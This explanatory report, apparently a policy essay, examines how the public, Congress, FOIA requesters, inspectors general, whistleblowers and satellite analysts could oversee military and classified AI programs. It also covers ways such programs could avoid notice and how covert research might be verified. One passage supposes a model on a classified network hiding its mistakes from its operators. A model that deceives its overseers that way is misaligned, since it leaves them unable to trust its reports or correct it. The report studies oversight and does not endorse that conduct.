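Another exception in the California law is less conspicuous but probably matters more. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The Pentagon's agreements with the labs allow "lawful operational use", so the exclusion covers nearly everything those agreements permit. A lab doesn't have to tell Californians or their state officials what might go wrong when the military uses its model legally.

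The laws are also vague about internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues note that companies following the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, are expected to describe how they use a model to develop other models. But neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal use or how much of that disclosure should be public.

### One model, two customers

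Suppose a California lab trains a single large model and makes two versions. It sells the first to the public in America and Europe, and provides the second, which refuses fewer requests, only to the Pentagon. In the lab's tests, the public version gives useful help with nerve agents in 2% of attempts and the Pentagon's version in 40%, entirely because the Pentagon's version refuses less often.

In California, the lab has to publish a transparency report on the public version, with a summary of its risk assessment, so readers might learn about the 2%. The Pentagon's version probably needs its own report if the changes are substantial, because the law applies whenever a company makes a frontier model available to a third party. The lab could black out the 40% and cite national security. It might also argue that a state can't regulate what the lab supplies to the federal government. If it published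 a redacted report, readers would learn that a military version existed and that its test results were sensitive. New York's law should work much the same way.

The Pentagon's version would be exempt from the EU's AI Act, and the lab isn't selling it in Europe anyway. But the public version is subject to the whole act. According to the act's preamble, a system with both military and civilian purposes is not exempt. The European Commission can demand access to the public version and test what it does without its safeguards. It might then find a figure close to the 40% without seeing any American secrets, but it would not have to publish the result.

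If the lab cancels the public version, the Europeans lose all their rights to information, and Californians are left with one redacted report. These laws therefore give outsiders a good deal of information about a military model only if the lab also sells a closely related model to everyone else.

### People who might watch for the public

The table rates the possible watchers, including those Congress is only considering, on "access" (what they can see) and "power to speak" (what they may tell the public).

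| Watcher | Access | Independence | Power to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Very good, for models that labs submit | Weak; the White House can remove their leaders | Weak since June 2026 |
| Congress | Good for committees, poor for single members | Strong, when another party holds the White House | Good, except for secrets |
| FOIA requesters | Government records only | Strong | Complete, for what they get |
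| Inspectors general | Very good inside their own agencies | Moderate; the president can fire them | Good, after officials remove secrets |
| Lab employees | Excellent, for their own work | Weak while they depend on the job | Moderate at a private lab, very weak in a classified program |
| Evaluators placed in companies by law | Potentially excellent | Depends on who appoints them | Depends on the law |

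### Congress asks

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's AI contracts on March 23, 2026, and again on July 6. In the second letter, she complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked ten questions and requested answers by July 20, in unclassified form as far as possible.

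Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements announced in May. She also asked whether the terms were the same for every company, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She asked whether AI helps select targets at any stage and how the Pentagon checks the results, whether it uses AI to analyze bulk data about Americans, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. No reply seems to be public.

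Hegseth could ignore her because a single senator cannot make him answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only if the majority party agrees. The Democrats' gains in the November elections may soon give subpoena power to some of the people asking questions.

By law, the president must also keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and defense committees get reports on the Pentagon's most restricted programs. But members who learn something alarming can do little with it. Senator Ron Wyden knew from secret briefings that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was untrue but could not publicly explain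 why, and the public found out three months later only because Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. A senator who disclosed a secret AI program this way would probably be safe from prison but could lose the committee seat that gave them access to it. Legislators also need to understand what they are told. A committee with two or three technical staff could much more easily check whether a contract bans domestic surveillance than whether a model is deceiving its operators.

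### What the Freedom of Information Act can reach

Anyone, including foreigners and companies, can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) by sending a description of the records they want to the agency that holds them. The agency is supposed to decide within 20 working days, though complicated requests often take months or years. It must release everything that no exemption covers, even if most of a page is blacked out. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue, and a judge can make the agency justify each omission.

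Three of the Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions matter most for AI labs. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers records that another law makes secret, including Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government. Companies once had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped that requirement, at least for information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of confidentiality. Exemption 4 would easily cover test results for an unreleased model.

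An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist. It would naturally respond this way to a question about a secret AI program, and the requester would not learn whether there was anything to sue over. The Intercept got more than 400 pages about the labs' contracts partly because the Pentagon had announced the contracts itself.

FOIA applies to agencies, not private companies, so a lab that moves closer to the government creates more records that people can request. Nobody can use FOIA to obtain the training logs of a lab that works entirely on its own premises. If the lab becomes a commercial tenant on Energy Department land, the department will hold a lease, inspection reports and emails about the project. If the lab runs a secured enclave, there will also be a contract, invoices and security approvals, though much of what they describe will be classified.

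In a fully classified program, most of the important records might belong to the government. The Energy Department's contracts with the companies that run its laboratories specify which records do, and FOIA covers those records. But the government could withhold nearly all of their contents under Exemption 1, which protects classified information. FOIA therefore yields the least information about this kind of program, even though it covers the most records there.

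Historians could still benefit, because agencies have to preserve important records and most classified ones become public after 25 years unless officials exempt them. Nuclear secrets have no such deadline. The page on which Manhattan Project officials credited themselves with stopping Soviet spies came out 70 years later. A delay that long would be far too late to correct a mistake in an AI program.

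### Inspectors general

The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct in the department, can demand its records, subpoena contractors and read classified files. The inspector general could read the prompts on a classified network, which Anthropic can't do, and check whether the military was using a model to watch Americans. Most of a lab's commercial research would be off limits unless the government ran the lab itself. This is because the inspector general's authority covers the department's programs and spending.

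Inspectors general report to Congress and often publish versions of their findings with the secrets removed. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general published a report criticizing Defense Secretary Hegseth for sending sensitive details of an attack in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. But the secretary can forbid the office to investigate some matters involving intelligence or sensitive operations, though Congress must be told. And in January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including those for the Defense and Energy departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Inspectors general now have to consider how much criticism the president will tolerate.

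### Employees who want to raise the alarm

An employee at a private lab who thinks a model is dangerous can report it in several ways. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper, but that person mostly risks being fired and sued.

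Once information is classified, employees can lawfully share it only with people who have clearances and a need to know. Federal law protects many employees of defense contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. It doesn't allow them to take classified details to the press. The rules for intelligence programs are stricter. An employee with an "urgent concern" tells an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

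Disclosure to Congress can fail when it is most needed. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks. Congress got it after Atkinson told its intelligence committees that a complaint existed. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

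A cleared researcher at an AI lab might find that a model on a classified network is hiding mistakes from its operators. The researcher could tell the Pentagon's inspector general, whose staff would have to judge whether the evidence was convincing. It could be a crime to tell an uncleared colleague, the California attorney general, or METR, the nonprofit that tests AI agents. The researcher's best option might be to look for the same fault in the commercial version. If it was there, the researcher could report it under California law without mentioning the military. If the fault was only in the military version, perhaps a few dozen people would ever hear of it.

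### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Some members of Congress want officials to see much more of what happens inside the labs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

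| Proposal | Main idea | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Creates a civilian regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version; not law |

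Only the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is about three generations of models at the current pace. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

An evaluator based at OpenAI could see unreleased models, internal use and the arguments over safety that no outsider hears about. OpenAI already hosts private assessors, but it chose them and could end the arrangement, whereas it couldn't remove a government evaluator. Of the available options, placing a government evaluator there would improve access the most.

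Independence is harder to secure. The Commerce Department already has a testing center, but the White House replaced its director after four days and stopped its reports. Evaluators employed by the same department could be treated the same way unless the law gave them fixed terms and their own budget. Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency is easier to question than the NSA, but being one did not keep the testing center independent.

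The evaluators would also need a legal duty to publish. The government already crash-tests cars and publishes the results for buyers. An AI evaluator couldn't publish everything, but could state whether a company's public account of a model matched what the evaluator had seen inside. That statement would reveal no weights, training methods or military secrets. If the law set a fixed date for it, a missed deadline would also be a warning to the public that something was wrong.

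## What a lab inside a government facility would still reveal

Congress has not yet put any evaluators inside AI companies. Until somebody with access has a duty to inform the public, outsiders have to infer what a lab is doing from things it can't easily hide, such as its buildings, electricity supply and job advertisements. Analysts call this open-source intelligence because it uses only material anyone can obtain. If a lab moved into a government facility, some of these signals would hardly change and others would disappear. The effect would depend largely on whether the lab was a commercial tenant, ran a secured enclave, or became part of a fully classified program.

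### Roofs, fans and power lines

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, tracks 96 AI data centers whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI's analysts usually hear of a site from the news, a company or a permit, and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers,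 each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Most estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI thinks its figure for the computers' power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The error can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

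A classified data center needs as much cooling as a commercial one, so this signal remains at all three degrees of hosting. Outsiders would lose the paperwork they check the images against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how useful the comparison can be. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations weren't finished. In Memphis, a hired aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data center that was supposed to have 15. Residents could complain because they knew the permitted number. At a classified site, they could still count turbines but might not know how many were allowed.

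Overhead images show a building's construction better than what happens afterward. The foundations can even suggest how many rows of computers it will hold. Once the roof is on, little visibly changes except the cars in the parking lot, though analysts can sometimes still tell whether the building is running. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* judges that one building at a Huawei data center in northern China was operating in August 2026, partly because moving fans had left colored smears in the image. Thermal cameras on drones can also show which buildings are hot, but the government can ban drones from its sites. NASA's free thermal satellite images have pixels about 100 meters wide, too coarse to pick out a cooling unit.

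A secured enclave may be the hardest of the three to spot from space. If a lab set aside 20 megawatts for secret work on a commercial campus of several hundred, the secret hall would look like the others. A large classified program would need its own campus, which would be much easier to notice but still hard to interpret.

The operator could hide some of the cooling indoors. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. An operator could also avoid notice by spreading the work over many small sites, since Epoch AI says it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts.

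Electricity use is a second source of evidence, which utilities and grid operators can follow more closely than the public can. Chips in a large training run tend to pause and restart together, so the power they draw can swing within seconds. A utility that records these swings might be able to tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, unless the data center uses batteries to smooth out the swings. A commercial tenant's power plants and grid connections normally go through public proceedings. A classified program could generate its own power on site, but it would still need a gas pipeline or a reactor, and local people would notice either one.

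### What 1.8 gigawatts could train

An outsider who knows only that a campus can draw 1.8 gigawatts, the capacity planned at Paducah, can estimate in four steps roughly what it could train.

1. Take off the power that cooling and other overheads use. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times what its computers draw if a big cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. Dividing 1,800 megawatts by 1.3 leaves 1,385 for the computers.
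2. Work out the number of chips. An Nvidia chip of the GB200 generation needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The campus could therefore run about 660,000 of them, or between 620,000 and 720,000 if the overhead is 1.4 or 1.2.
3. Convert the total to a common unit. Analysts compare chips by how many of Nvidia's older H100 chips would do the same work. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's in Atlanta both provide about 1,200 "H100 equivalents" per megawatt, which gives this campus about 1.7 million.
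4. Multiply by speed and time. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that most labs seem to use for training. Assume that the chips average 30% of that over a 30-day month, after delays and breakdowns.

The result is 1.66 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 2.59 million seconds, or about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations a month.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
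| Total power divided by computers' power | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Power for computers | 1,286 MW | 1,385 MW | 1,500 MW |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | 790 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| H100 equivalents on the campus | 1.0 million | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| Average share of top speed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Operations per month | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.1 × 10²⁷ |

The low case uses the efficiency of Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana, which runs on Amazon's own chips. The high case uses the efficiency that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects for that site in 2028, after newer chips arrive. A campus finished in 2031, as Paducah is supposed to be, could be more efficient still. If the 1.8 gigawatts was estimated by counting fans, the usual error would widen the range to between 0.7 × 10²⁷ and 10 × 10²⁷. The highest plausible figure would then be about 14 times the lowest, without accounting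 for how much of the campus the lab uses for training.

Even so, the estimate is useful for judging the campus's scale. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the central case, this campus would exceed that threshold in about 28 hours. It would also have 1.5 times the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A lab with this campus alone would probably fall somewhat short of that, but would certainly be a serious competitor.

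The estimate leaves out most of what people want to know about a lab:

- Purpose: The same chips could train one giant model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions, and the building would look the same.
- User: Companies often keep their rental deals secret. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative", although Google owns the chips.
- Methods: A lab with better training methods needs less computing for an equally good model.
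- Capability: Nobody can reliably predict from the computing alone what a model will be able to do.
- Safety: A carefully tested model and a reckless one use the same electricity.

A rival checking whether a lab had really slowed down would face the same problem. It might see the fans stop if the lab switched everything off. But if the lab promised to stop training and went on serving customers, the fans would keep turning whether or not training had stopped.

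### Restrictions on satellite images

Counting fans takes very sharp images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and most of these images come from commercial satellites. The US government has two ways to make American companies withhold them.

The government can formally restrict satellite images through an order under the companies' licenses. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the Commerce Department can temporarily limit what a company photographs or sells after the defense secretary or secretary of state decides that national security or foreign policy requires it. However, the standard license includes this power only if nobody outside the American licensing system can match the satellite's images. If a foreign company already sells much the same images, the American company is exempt, since an order would hurt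 its business without hiding anything.

In 2026, during the war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs first delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On April 4 it said it would withhold them indefinitely at the government's request, and that the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same, according to a Reuters report by Shakil (2026). The policy applied to images taken since March 9, and KeepTrack (2026) stresses that the government requested it but did not order it. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that Planet called its decision voluntary and promised to release some images case by case, including when it considered them in the public interest.

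*Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reports that Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July. In November the government was again pressing satellite companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026).

There is no public sign that the government has asked anyone to withhold images of an American data center. Such a request would be harder to justify in peacetime, for a building that people can see from the road. But the government can make a request without a legal finding, and companies that also sell it images have a reason to agree. Officials could justify the request by arguing that a classified AI site is a target for sabotage.

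A request like that would mainly affect the public, since China and Russia have their own satellites. Independent researchers could still try the European company Airbus, which Epoch AI already uses, and Europe's free Sentinel-2 images. Sentinel-2's pixels are ten meters wide, so researchers could see cleared land and new roofs but couldn't count the fans. They would know that a huge data center existed but have only a vague idea of its power.

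### Chips, builders and budgets

An outsider who can't count a site's cooling fans might still learn something from the companies that sell the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML is one of a handful of firms that supply the chipmaking machines. High-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a large order is hard to hide among ordinary electronics.

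Nvidia and its suppliers would therefore know about a big purchase at any of the three degrees of hosting. The public would know much less, because Nvidia has to tell investors when one customer accounts for a tenth or more of its sales but doesn't have to name the customer. The government could also buy chips through a contractor, or the lab could bring chips it already owned. Google's chips would be harder to track because it designs them itself, though other companies still help make them.

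O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that could prove where they are or how much training they have done. An inspector might then learn how a site used its chips without seeing any secrets. But the owner would have to accept the chips and share what they report, and nobody has yet shown that such chips could withstand tampering by a determined state.

Construction is even harder to hide. A gigawatt campus takes thousands of workers, who fill local hotels and talk in local bars. If the lab is a commercial tenant, reporters can ask them what they are building. A classified program would vet the people who work on its most sensitive rooms, but electricians don't need to know what the computers are for, so they couldn't reveal much more than the size of the building. Construction workers also stop being useful sources once they finish, and a completed data center needs far fewer people than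 the Manhattan Project did.

The cost is probably the best evidence of scale after the building itself. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so a 1.8-gigawatt campus would cost about $54 billion, including about $36 billion for servers and networks. All US intelligence agencies together spend roughly $100 billion a year. A president could hardly hide a campus of this size in that budget for long from the committees that approve it, although those committees might not tell anyone else.

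If a listed lab paid for the campus itself, the spending would show up in its accounts, as Anthropic's did. But a secured enclave might cost only a few hundred million dollars, which a large lab could include in its general computing costs without telling investors anything false.

### Staff who leave and papers that stop

When a lab begins secret work, its staff may change before its buildings do. The lab starts to list security clearances as a requirement in job advertisements. Researchers move to Tennessee or New Mexico and stop saying what they work on. The departure of foreign researchers would be particularly informative, because few of them could get clearances. If a lab suddenly lost most of its Chinese, Indian and European researchers without announcing layoffs, competitors would soon guess why, since many of those researchers would apply to them for jobs.

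This would mostly apply to a fully classified program. A commercial tenant could keep all its staff, and an enclave might need only a few dozen cleared employees. A lab could also find other work for its foreign researchers, or recruit through a contractor with an inconspicuous name.

Outsiders might also notice that researchers had stopped publishing. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, noticed this about American physicists while he was training as a bomber engineer during the war. American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history by David Holloway. Flerov correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

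Flerov could easily have been wrong. Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear research for more urgent work, and the Americans might have done the same. But he knew the field well enough to see that its leading scientists would not normally abandon such an exciting subject all at once. He also had good reason to think a bomb was possible. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he had sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb.

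He couldn't tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got or how they planned to build a bomb. It's also unclear whether his letter changed anything, as Stalin may never have seen it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that Soviet spies had sent Moscow a British report on how to make a bomb in October 1941, six months before the letter. Officials did nothing with it at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived. The physicist had reached the same basic conclusion as the spies from what he could find in a library.

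Silence from AI labs would be weaker evidence of a secret project now because they already keep so much to themselves. Suppose an observer starts out believing there is a 10% chance that a secret project exists. In a field where scientists publish freely, the chance that papers stop might be 90% if there is a secret project and 5% if there isn't, so the observer should raise the estimate to 67% when they stop. But if labs rarely publish their training methods anyway, the chance of seeing no papers might be 95% with a secret project and 80% without one, and the estimate should rise only to 12%.

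These percentages are only illustrations, but they suggest that the best things to watch are those a lab still publishes regularly, such as system cards, accounts of its agents' misbehavior and papers by well-known safety researchers. If OpenAI stopped publishing all of these within a few months, while its computing kept growing, people would notice. A commercial tenant would have no legal reason to stop, and if a lab had an enclave, only the people who worked in it would have to stop. Whoever ran a classified program carefully would have its researchers keep publishing minor papers under their own names, which would fool most readers but perhaps not a rival who knew what those researchers were capable of.

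### Products and leaks

Products are the public's most informative signal, because anyone can test them. A lab that is a tenant or has an enclave would keep selling models for the same commercial reasons as before, but a fully classified program might sell nothing.

If a commercial lab joined such a program, it could keep releasing weaker models as cover. Outsiders might still notice that it had far more computing power than its customers could plausibly use. But they would need to know how much computing power each answer takes and how many answers the lab sells, and labs publish neither figure. The lab could also truthfully say it was using the rest for research.

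The Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test in August 1949. An American detection system, finished just in time, picked it up, and President Truman told the world three weeks later. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* points out that without that system the test might have remained a secret. By contrast, a lab can train and test a superhuman AI model without sending anything detectable beyond its walls. Other countries might first learn of the model when somebody used it, for instance to break into their computers, and even then they might not know whose it was.

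Leaks can reveal things that satellite images of a building can't, including a model's capabilities and what the staff worry about. Classification also suppresses leaks more directly than it suppresses other signals, because it makes it a crime to tell a reporter about the work. Leaks and satellite images work best together. People may dismiss one anonymous employee's claim that a secret model is running in a certain building, but the claim becomes much more believable if satellite images show that cooling equipment appeared there when the employee said it did.

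The table compares the signals at each degree of hosting, assuming that the enclave is a small part of a commercial lab.

| Signal | What it shows | Who sees it best | Tenant | Enclave | Classified program | How to suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size, stage of construction | Foreign states; public, less sharply | Strong | Very weak | Strong | Indoor cooling, small sites, pressure on image companies |
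| Thermal images | Which buildings are running | Foreign states | Moderate | Very weak | Moderate | Drone bans, constant running |
| Electricity | Maximum computing, perhaps training | Utilities, grid operators | Strong | Weak | Moderate | On-site power, batteries |
| Chip purchases | Number and type of chips | Chipmakers, US government | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Contractors, chips the lab already owns |
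| Construction labor | Size, schedule | Local people | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Vetted workers, little information |
| Hiring and departures | Change of purpose | Rival labs | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Contractors, moving staff to other work |
| Papers that stop | Possible secret work | Other researchers | Weak | Very weak | Moderate | Minor papers as cover |
| Budgets | Scale | Investors, Congress | Strong | Weak | Weak for the public, good for some committees | Secret budgets, broad accounting categories |
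| Product releases | Capabilities | Everyone | Strong | Strong, except for secret versions | Very weak | Keeping the best model internal |
| Leaks | Purpose, methods, safety | Journalists, rivals, spies | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Prosecution, fewer staff |

Most of what outsiders can still observe about a classified program concerns its size. Products and leaks, the main signals of a lab's capabilities and safety practice, would decline most.

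### Why research is harder to see than training

People who want countries to agree on limits to AI have thought hardest about how to detect a hidden project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check that nobody was doing banned AI research under an international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors such a halt. His catalog has 28 mechanisms, some of them not ready for use:

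- Eight are for finding covert projects, including whistleblowers, ordinary spying, interviews with researchers and sting operations.
- Twelve are for organizations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and AI systems that review the organization's code.
- Five check what known chips are doing, for example by examining training runs for new methods.
- Three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

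A government that refused to cooperate could block most of these. Resident auditors would need permission to enter, although there is a good precedent for them: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but none ever has. If the United States ran a classified AI program and had signed no agreement, other countries would have to rely mainly on spies, satellites and whistleblowers.

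Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find a covert project. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The US government is very unlikely to pay people to expose its own secret program, but a rival government might shelter them, as Russia sheltered Edward Snowden.

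Intelligence agencies could watch for large training runs because they need a huge number of chips working together for weeks or months, and the power to run them. Barnett and Scher judged in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) that countries could probably see one another's AI projects fairly well for this reason, but warned that this could change.

Research can require much less computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server. The 1.8-gigawatt campus would have about 200,000 times as much computing power, so nobody could find such an experiment by looking for heat or power lines. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world.

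The finding may exaggerate how easily a secret project could advance. Barnett could study only methods that outsiders know about, and the labs' secret methods may have needed more computing. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and Scher cites research showing that several of the most important advances help much more at large scale. A secret team would therefore eventually have to test its ideas on more chips, so Scher would have inspectors check large training runs for methods nobody had seen before. A team could do its early research unseen, but it would risk discovery when it tried to use the results on a monitored campus. The inspections wouldn't work if the campus was classified, because the inspectors could not get in.

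Automation will weaken the signals that come from people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow many of them. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will change jobs, publish papers, gossip with friends at other labs or threaten to go to the press. AI systems do these things only if somebody lets them, and a lab can copy them or erase their memories at any time.

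Automation could make monitoring easier in one respect, since inspectors can read everything an AI researcher writes without violating anyone's privacy. But if the lab doesn't cooperate, outsiders would have to rely on physical signals. How well those work depends on how much computing automated research needs, which nobody outside the labs knows yet. If progress requires millions of AI researchers running large experiments, a secret project will need a campus that satellites can find. But if a few thousand chips are enough, the project could fit inside an ordinary government building that needs no more cooling than its neighbors.
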